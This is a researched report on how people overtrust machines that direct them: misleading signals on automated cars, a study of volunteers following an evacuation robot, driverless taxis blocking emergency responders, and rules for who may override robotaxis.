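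A marker lamp showing that a computer is driving would at least save pedestrians from trying to make eye contact with a driver. It could also make them careless, because they may assume the computer will always stop. ISO noted in 2018 that some people might take advantage of such cars.

### What Waymo's roof displays

Waymo's cars have a display on the roof dome. It can show pedestrians a symbol that means the car is yielding to them, and show drivers behind the car a yellow pedestrian symbol that means someone is crossing. Electrek (2023) reported that icons on the roof alert people near the door when a passenger is about to get out. The dome can also show a customer's initials to help them find the right car.

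These are mostly reports about the car, its passengers or what it has detected. The yellow symbol is especially useful because it shows a driver in the next lane, who can't see the pedestrian past the Waymo, why the car has stopped. That gives the driver a reason not to overtake. It can't help if the driver isn't looking or is approaching from the other direction.

The symbol for pedestrians is closer to an instruction, whatever Waymo intends, because people have learned from traffic lights that a lighted walking figure means "go". But a traffic light also shows a red light to the cars that would cross the pedestrian's path, which Waymo can't do.

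### Fifty crossings on a virtual street

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what people do when a display that has always been right is suddenly wrong. Sixty students and employees, aged 18 to 35, took part at the University of Leeds. A virtual street with one lane, about 4.2 meters wide, was projected in a 9-by-4-meter room where participants could walk freely and see their own bodies. In each of 50 trials, a car came around a blind corner at 30 mph and the participant decided whether to cross.

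The car had a thick band of white light that pulsed to signal that the car was yielding. The light signalled only what the car was doing, so the experiment did not test a "walk" sign. Participants read in the consent form that the car was yielding if the light was on, and might or might not yield if it was off. In each block of 12 trials, the car yielded with the light on six times, yielded with it off twice and drove through with it off four times. For half the participants, the light came on one second before the car started braking, and for the other half, one second after.

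People entered the road earlier and trusted the car more when the light was on. After 36 trials, each person had seen 18 correct signals, plus one in practice. In the 37th trial, the light came on when the car was 38 meters away, but the car kept going at 30 mph.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues report that 19 of the 53 people in the analysis (36 percent) were on the road when the car passed. The virtual car hit some of them because they were more than a meter into the lane. At that speed the car took about 2.8 seconds to arrive, slightly less than most people need to walk across the lane, so even those who stepped out at once had no time to spare. Each of the 53 had already been through 12 trials in which the car drove through with its light off. In those 636 trials, people were on the road only four times.

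The researchers had excluded seven other people for often walking in front of cars that weren't yielding, sometimes without slowing down. Leaving them out makes the participants' earlier behavior look more careful than the whole group's was, but the results were generally similar when the researchers included everyone.

Almost everyone had stopped at the edge of the road before the light came on. Some then started walking immediately and realized too late that the car wasn't slowing. Others noticed in time and stepped back. About two-thirds were off the road when the car passed, so most people still paid some attention to how the car moved. But the rest responded to a report about the car much as they would to an instruction.

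### After the first false signal

Trust fell to about 2 on a 10-point scale after the false signal, then recovered almost at once when the light was correct again. Kaleefathullah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Holländer and colleagues in which a car sometimes kept its speed while displaying a green walking symbol. Trust again dropped sharply and returned quickly. A quick recovery is sensible if the fault is rare, but a pedestrian can't know whether it is after one failure.

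The Leeds participants then did 12 more normal trials before the light gave a second false signal. This time nobody in the group with the early light was on the road when the car passed, but 5 of the 25 people with the late light were. The researchers had expected the early light to be more dangerous because it encouraged people to go before the car had begun to brake. They suggest that an early light gave people time to check whether the car was slowing and still benefit from the signal, while people with a late light had to choose between checking and going. They call this speculation, and it needs a replication. If this explanation is right, a display should come on early enough for people to check that the car is slowing before they cross.

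The results could be better or worse on a real street. Being hit in a simulator doesn't hurt, so people may have taken more chances than they would in traffic. The simulation also had no sound and only one car. But participants had seen only 19 correct signals, and someone in a city full of robotaxis could see that many in a week. This is the same pattern as automation complacency, except that the pedestrian never agreed to supervise the car.

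A signal can mislead people even when it is accurate. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might light up because it is yielding to someone farther down the road, and the wrong person might act on the signal. ISO raised the same problem in 2018 with the example of a motorcyclist who sees a signal meant for a pedestrian. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a light may be meant for someone else, but this would make the light less useful, since everyone would have to check the car's movement anyway.

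### More than one lane

Newer experiments confirm that people like these displays and respond to them. Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, found that pedestrians crossed earlier and more confidently with displays, and reported feeling safer, with more trust and understanding. Participants ranked visual features such as text and an external speedometer as more necessary than sounds. In *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study, people took the roles of pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. With a display, average trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72, and ratings of how understandable the car was rose from 3.11 to 3.93.

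When the display is right, crossing earlier saves time and keeps traffic moving. But the Leeds participants also crossed earlier and reported more trust, and about a third of them then walked in front of a car. Earlier crossing and higher trust can't show by themselves that a display makes people safer. A study would also have to test whether people notice when the display is wrong.

*Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) comes closer to the situation that worried ISO. Participants crossed a virtual-reality street with automated cars in two lanes while researchers tracked their eyes. Some cars had "egocentric" displays, which give messages from the pedestrian's point of view, such as "walk". Others had "allocentric" displays, which give them from the car's point of view, such as "stopping", and some had no display. When the cars in the second lane had no display, an egocentric display on the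 first lane's cars misled significantly more pedestrians than an allocentric one did.

This qualifies the Leeds result. An instruction can mislead people about cars other than the one displaying it, while a report can mislead them if it is false. The finding supports ISO's older advice to avoid instructions, at least on streets with several lanes. It doesn't show that reports are harmless there, because a pedestrian who sees that one car is stopping may still assume the next one will too.

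Participants' stated trust in automated cars and in displays did not significantly predict who was misled. A campaign that only made people more skeptical of robotaxis might therefore do little good. Teaching people the habit of stopping at the edge of each new lane and looking again would probably be more useful.

### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would let a mobile robot choose their way out of a building that seemed to be on fire.

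A robot labeled as an emergency guide, controlled by a hidden researcher, first led each volunteer to a meeting room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot went there efficiently. For the other half, it went into the wrong room and circled around before finding the right one. The volunteer then closed the door and completed a questionnaire while the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and a smoke alarm went off.

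When each volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through was in another direction and had an exit sign. All 26 people went where the robot pointed, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Afterwards, 21 of the 26 said that following the robot meant they trusted it, and some gave its label as the reason.

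The researchers then tried more obvious faults on 16 other people. Ten saw the robot break down before the alarm and were told by an experimenter that it was broken, but nearly all followed it anyway. The robot also broke down for the other six, and during the alarm it pointed into a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Two tried to go in, two stayed beside the robot until a researcher fetched them, and two left the way they had come.

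Before the experiment, the team wanted to know whether people would trust a rescue robot at all. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, says in the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) that a more important question may be "how to prevent them from trusting these robots too much".

### Did they trust the robot or the building?

It isn't clear that the 26 people over-relied on the robot, because they had little evidence that its direction was wrong. There was smoke in front of them, an alarm was sounding, and the robot was pointing to another way out. Its earlier detour was a reason to doubt its competence but didn't show that the back exit was blocked, so someone who doubted the robot might still have thought it reasonable to try that exit. The dark room is better evidence of over-reliance, because people could see that the direction was bad, but only two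 of six tried to follow it.

The samples are also small. If none of 13 people who had watched the robot get lost refused to follow it, the true share who would refuse could still be as high as about one in five.

The volunteers may instead have trusted the people behind the robot. They were taking part in a university study in a university building, and could reasonably assume that nobody would let a machine labeled as an emergency guide lead them into a fire. They would have been right, since Georgia Tech's Fire Safety Office supported the research. Some may also have suspected that the smoke was part of the study and gone along with it.

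People who saw the robot get lost followed it no less often than those who hadn't, which suggests they weren't relying on its record. In the team's earlier simulations, which had no real corridor or smoke, people did lose trust in a robot that had made mistakes. Something about the physical setting, perhaps the building, the staff or the urgency of the alarm, seems to have outweighed the robot's record.

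The case of the broken robot counts against the simplest version of the rival interpretation. An experimenter had told those volunteers that the robot wasn't working, so people who trusted the experimenter had a reason to ignore it. But they may have thought that a robot could lose its way to a meeting room and still have a working fire program, much as an elevator's emergency phone can work when the elevator doesn't. The robot was also hard to ignore because it was the only brightly lit thing in a smoky corridor.

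In a later field study, *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Serena Booth and colleagues put a robot outside a locked student dormitory, where it asked passersby to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so. When the robot posed as a food delivery service, 16 of 21 did. The study tested whether people would open a door for a robot, not whether they would follow one, but it suggests that people respond more to a machine's apparent role than to the fact that it is a robot. A robot acting as an "emergency guide" during a fire alarm has an even more convincing role than one delivering food.

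Wagner still thinks that people trust robots too much. A summary of a later talk, the University of Notre Dame's *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, says that simulations, virtual reality and physical experiments show that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't. More experiments of the same kind make it less likely that the 2016 result was a fluke, but they can't rule out the rival interpretation if participants always know that a university is running the study. The World Economic Forum article quotes Robinette as saying, "We don't know why people trust or don't trust machines."

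A more decisive test would replace the robot with a cardboard arrow pointing to the same exit. If nearly everyone followed the arrow too, the robot itself would explain little of why people went where it pointed. A second group could see the robot after a stranger had wheeled it in from the street, when it had no label and no connection to the building.

The same doubt applies to the Leeds experiment. Its participants had read on a consent form that the light meant the car was yielding, so those who stepped out may have been trusting the researchers as much as the car. On a real street, people would get that assurance from a company or a traffic authority, if they got it at all. Most plausibly, people's trust in a machine that leads them is partly trust in whoever put it there. Such trust is often reasonable, since nobody can inspect every sign, elevator and traffic light, but people can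 also wrongly trust a machine simply because it looks official.

### What a machine that leads owes its followers

Someone who follows a machine's directions should be able to get a reason for them, preferably one they can check. An evacuation robot could display "fire at the front entrance" beside its arrow. A person who had just seen clear air there would then know something was wrong, which an arrow alone would not reveal. When a car signals a pedestrian to cross, its slowing down is usually reason enough. Any stated reason should be short, because a long explanation would be useless in smoke or traffic, and accurate, because a false reason might persuade people more than a bare arrow.

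Followers also need a visible way to refuse. A pedestrian can stay on the curb, but a car that waits with its light pulsing puts pressure on him, especially when drivers behind it start honking. The car could treat a step back or a wave as a refusal, turn off the signal and drive on. A robot should never block the other exits or hide them from view. It also needs a way to respond to people like the two who stood beside it in the corridor, neither following it nor looking for another way out. If nobody has moved after a few seconds, it could point to the marked exit. Passengers need a stronger means of refusal because the car is already carrying them.

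Finally, someone must be held responsible when a machine directs people wrongly. If a taxi displays "walk" and a van in the next lane hits the man who obeys, the taxi hasn't touched anyone, so people will first look to blame the van's driver and the man who walked without looking. Either could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. Britain's 2024 Act may not help much, because telling a pedestrian to cross is probably not a traffic infraction. The Highway Code advises British drivers not to wave pedestrians across, but waving is not an offense by itself.

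A company that has its car display "walk" rather than "stopping" should therefore share responsibility for what happens to the pedestrian in the next lane, even if its own car behaved perfectly. It should also keep a record of what the display showed, since an injured pedestrian will have trouble proving it afterwards. Responsibility for an evacuation robot should fall on whoever put it in the corridor and labeled it a guide. If people follow the robot because they assume someone competent has checked it, whoever deploys it has to make sure that check was done.

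## Who can overrule a driverless taxi: passengers, police and fire crews

An ambulance driver whose way is blocked by a driverless taxi needs somebody to move it. Early on March 1, 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others on West Sixth Street in Austin. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a driverless Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance on its way to the victims, according to The Austin Chronicle.

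A customer had ordered the car after the shooting. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* reports that, according to Waymo, the software detected a blocked road and began a U-turn, then yielded partway through when another ambulance appeared. Stopping for an ambulance is normally correct, but stopping halfway through a U-turn leaves the car sideways across the street.

A police officer got into the car and drove it away, apparently after using its external speaker to talk to the company, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the car was in a nearby parking garage within a minute and a half of the officer's arrival. The ambulance took another route. The head of the emergency medical service said that crews had been on the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the blockage had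 affected any patient.

### The cars that ignored hand signals

A second blockage that night lasted longer but got less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos were lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances were backing up behind them. Police and firefighters spent several minutes waving the cars on to the south. The traffic light went through several cycles in that time, so a red light alone doesn't explain why the cars didn't move. They moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

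Austin expects companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency by drawing a digital boundary, or geofence, around it. Waymo's geofence that night was late and much smaller than the city expected. The size matters because a geofence with half the radius covers only a quarter of the area.

A police lieutenant told the council that since July 2023 automated cars had struggled to follow people directing traffic, and that they obeyed traffic lights more reliably than they obeyed officers. This is a serious weakness, since officers direct traffic when the usual signals don't suit the situation. In October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water.

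Other cities have had similar trouble. In Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). In July 2026, NHTSA said it had identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and demanded that the companies fix it (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

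It's hard to tell how driverless cars compare with human drivers in this respect. Austin had logged 248 incidents of all kinds with automated vehicles by April 2026, but nobody independently verifies the reports, and the city keeps no comparable list for ordinary cars. Human drivers also panic and stop in front of ambulances, but a firefighter can usually get them to move by shouting.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

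On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote agent for confirmation before the car crosses. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

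Remote assistance works with few agents because cars normally need help at different times. In an invented example, 70 agents who spend 30 seconds on each question can answer 140 a minute, far more than the 20 that 1,000 cars normally send. In a power failure, those cars might reach 400 dark signals a minute and send questions about half of them. The backlog would then grow by 60 questions a minute. After ten minutes, 600 questions would be waiting, and the next car to ask would stand in the road for more than four minutes. Stanford CIS, an internet law center at Stanford University, sees a difficulty in treating each automated vehicle as independent rather than as part of a broader system.

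Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's own data. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority instead writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The count of stoppages is more plausible, because one car can stall several times and 1,500 cars would have been about half of Waymo's national fleet.

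At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power failure. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car in person.

KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency personnel once spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was meant to be the backup for cars that couldn't operate on their own, but the same surge in requests for remote help that caused the cars to fail also slowed down the hotline.

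At a hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo apologized and agreed with the city that first responders had to move too many of its cars. It declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

Waymo's main technical remedy is to give its cars information about power failures so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. This should shorten the backlog, and a human's confirmation adds little if the software already handles a four-way stop well. But it also removes a human check when the streets are unusually confusing. Such a check can make things worse, as it did with the school bus in Austin, so removing it isn't obviously a loss. Whether the change is safe depends on how often the remote agents had been correcting the software at dark signals, which Waymo has not published.

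### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to redirect

California's 2026 rules require companies that run driverless cars to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send a company an emergency geofencing message, and within two minutes it must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. Each car must have a two-way voice link so that a firefighter beside it can talk to a remote human. The geofencing duty comes from AB 1777, which also lets the police issue notices of noncompliance.

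These limits would have made a large difference to the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes. They might also have prevented the first blockage in Austin if Texas had had them. The Waymo stopped on Nueces Street about eight minutes after the first emergency call, so officials would have had about six minutes to send the message and still leave the company its two minutes.

The rules help less with a car that has already stalled. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and a car whose software can't find a way across an intersection may also be unable to leave the area. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car remotely works at only 2 mph, so even an agent who answers in 20 seconds may have no quick way to move the car, and somebody may still have to get in and drive it.

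Texas relies more on planning. Under rules due to take effect at the end of May 2026, a company needs the state's authorization to carry passengers and must submit a plan for how emergency crews should deal with its vehicles. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to cases in which robotaxis blocked first responders. The state can suspend or revoke an authorization. It has barred cities from regulating these vehicles since 2017, so Austin can ask for a 1,000-foot geofence but can't require one.

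An established procedure let the officer on Nueces Street move the car quickly, so a plan is useful. But the crews at Sixth and Guadalupe were also dealing with a company that had published a guide for them and offered training. A time limit gives a city something to measure, and a company that misses it can't defend itself by saying it followed its plan.

### What a passenger can and can't do

A Waymo passenger can change the destination in the app, call a support agent, and press a button to have the car pull over. She can't drive the car or order it to continue when the software stops it.

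For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, a study from China, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had recently ridden in robotaxis and took 22 rides themselves. On one ride, the car began driving abnormally slowly. The researcher inside panicked and wanted to stop it and get out, but couldn't see an emergency button. The researcher eventually found a telephone icon on the screen and explained the problem to customer service, and a remote safety driver took over and stopped the car. Nobody explained afterwards what had gone wrong.

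The car had a way to call for help, but a frightened passenger had to search for it. Deng and He then inspected the emergency equipment in several cars and found an SOS button placed inconspicuously above the front passenger seat, with no explanation of what it did. One car's safety video told passengers to press an emergency button to open the door, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice. Conflicting instructions like these may delay a passenger in an emergency.

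Another rider had the opposite problem: the car stopped when he wanted it to go on. It let him out beside a 200-meter guardrail, and he had to walk along the road next to passing traffic. He had picked the spot in the app, which didn't show the guardrail. A human driver would have rolled forward if asked, but this car offered no way to ask. A third rider sat for ten or twenty minutes while their robotaxi and another faced each other at a turn, each apparently waiting for the other to move.

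Riders in the study also couldn't choose among routes or ask for a short stop to buy a bottle of water. Both are minor inconveniences on most trips. Being unable to get out, or having to get out somewhere dangerous, is a more serious loss of autonomy, because a saved preference or an apology doesn't make up for it at the time.

### Every override can be misused

Each way of overruling a driverless car also gives power to someone who shouldn't have it, so these cars shouldn't simply obey more people.

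| Way of overruling the car | Intended user | What it can do | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Passenger | Make the car pull over | One passenger forces another to get out in a deserted street |
| Call to support | Passenger | Bring in a human who can help | A caller invents a danger to get special treatment |
| Hand signals | Police and firefighters | Send the car past a red light or turn it back | A stranger in a reflective vest diverts the car |
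| Taking the wheel | Police and firefighters | Clear the road at once | A thief drives off |
| Hotline | Police and dispatchers | Have a stuck car moved | An impostor asks where a particular passenger is |
| Emergency geofence | Emergency officials | Keep a whole fleet out of an area | A false message strands everyone who needs a ride there |

An order to drive on is the hardest case. If two men stand in front of a robotaxi at night and shout at a woman alone inside, the car stops because it must not run people over, and the men can trap her. She would want a button that made the car go, but the same button would let an angry passenger drive at protesters blocking a street.

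A compromise is to let the order change the car's plan but keep its collision avoidance on. The car could then reverse or turn away if there was room, which would often be enough. If the men had surrounded it, the button would do nothing, and she would depend on locked doors, a support agent and the police. A human driver might have frightened the men off by edging forward, but letting the software or every passenger do this would probably endanger more people than it rescued.

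Checking who is giving an order reduces misuse but takes time, and the right amount of checking depends on how much harm a false order could do. Someone could remotely empty a district of taxis with a forged geofencing message, so these messages need strong proof of the sender's identity, which officials can set up before any emergency. An officer who gets into one car is visible to its cameras, and the company can record who moved it and where. It makes sense to let the officer act first and to verify their identity afterwards, especially if an ambulance is waiting.

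Even a legitimate order can hurt someone. The Waymo on Nueces Street was on its way to a customer who had ordered it after the shooting. Quickly geofencing a large area would have kept the car out of the ambulance's way, but it might have left the customer without a ride out of the area. Emergency crews should usually have priority, because they are trying to reach people who may die. The company could still tell the customer that the car can't come and give them a pickup point outside the boundary.

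### What robotaxi riders say they want

Deng and He interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 in October and November 2025. All of them had ridden in robotaxis, some only once and one more than 100 times, so they spoke from experience. Sixteen had used Apollo Go, the service of the Chinese company Baidu. The interviews can't show what share of the public feels the same way.

Many of the riders felt freer in a robotaxi than with a human driver. They could open the windows, choose the music and talk as they liked without negotiating with a stranger. One said the robotaxi felt like the car she had ordered, while a human-driven one felt like the driver's car. Yet these riders had less influence over the trip than an ordinary taxi passenger, who can name another route or ask the driver to wait. They felt in control of the ride all the same, much as the drivers in the Delft simulator could feel in control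 while reacting late.

When riders asked for more influence, they mostly wanted to state an aim and let the car work out how to meet it. They suggested a faster mode for when they were in a hurry and a smoother one for an elderly passenger. Several wanted an explanation when the car braked hard or stayed stopped for a long time, and one wanted a physical emergency button that works without a network connection.

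One woman was wary of a speed setting because, she said, if a rider raised the speed and the car then couldn't react in time, the crash would be the rider's fault. Another rider feared that he might be to blame even without such a setting, because the car wouldn't have been on the road if he hadn't ordered it. His fear goes too far, since a taxi passenger isn't normally responsible for the driving. Her worry is more reasonable, and a company could address it by offering only speeds at which it is willing to take responsibility for the car's driving.

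Riders' willingness to get into cars they couldn't redirect is weak evidence that they accepted being led, because low fares were a main reason for trying the service. One rider compared seven or eight yuan for a robotaxi with about 30 for an ordinary taxi. At a quarter of the price, people may put up with a route or stopping place that they would otherwise refuse.

### Does more information make people delegate more?

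*Information vs situation* (2025) tested whether people hand over more of the driving when the car gives them more information. In late 2023 and early 2024, 206 licensed drivers aged 20 to 73, recruited online, viewed still images with a short narration. In one story, another car cut in dangerously on a highway. In the other, the participant's car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view.

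Half the participants saw a simple display with navigation and speed. The other half also saw what the car had detected and what it was about to do. At three points in each story, the researchers asked "What do you do?" and matched the answers to SAE levels. Checking a phone counted as accepting Level 3, watching the road as Level 2, putting hands back on the wheel as Level 1, and taking over as Level 0.

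The detailed display raised trust and comfort at several points, though mostly by a little. It significantly changed the level people accepted at only one of the six points, when the car slowed down in the suburb. The effect there was 0.21 on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means everyone with the detailed display accepted a higher level than everyone without it.

The setting mattered far more. People let the car do less on the highway than in the suburb at every point, with effects between 0.36 and 0.64 when the researchers compared separate groups. This makes sense if people were judging the danger of the situation as well as the quality of the car. The display may have helped in the suburb because nothing outside the window explained why the car had slowed down, whereas on the highway people could see the other car cutting in. The Chinese riders likewise wanted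 explanations mainly for unusual behavior.

All of these choices were hypothetical, and nobody made them in a moving vehicle. They may not predict what people would actually do, since drivers' stated intentions in the Leeds trials of speed limiters were a poor guide to how they drove. The study also covered automation only up to Level 3, so its participants could always take the wheel. Passengers in a driverless taxi can't, so they may need more reassurance before getting in, or they may give the matter less thought because there is nothing to take over.

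An older and much broader survey on delegation, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), collected 992 usable responses from American online workers about 100 tasks, including driving to work, diagnosing cancer and reading bedtime stories to a child. Each person judged one task and chose among four arrangements: a human does it alone, a human leads with a machine's help, a machine leads with a human's help, or a machine does everything.

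People most often wanted the human to lead with the machine helping. None of the 100 tasks had an average response closest to full automation. Trust in the machine's ability was the best predictor of how much people would delegate, with a correlation of 0.52 for tasks they would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would leave to an expert. Whether people thought they needed an explanation had no clear relation to how much they would delegate, which fits the weak effect of the detailed display six years later.

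The survey is a poor guide to current opinion, because hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless taxi in 2019. Each version also had only four or five answers per task, too few to establish what people thought about driving in particular. Many passengers probably want a car to do all of the driving without consulting them but to stop as soon as they tell it to, and none of the four arrangements covers that preference.
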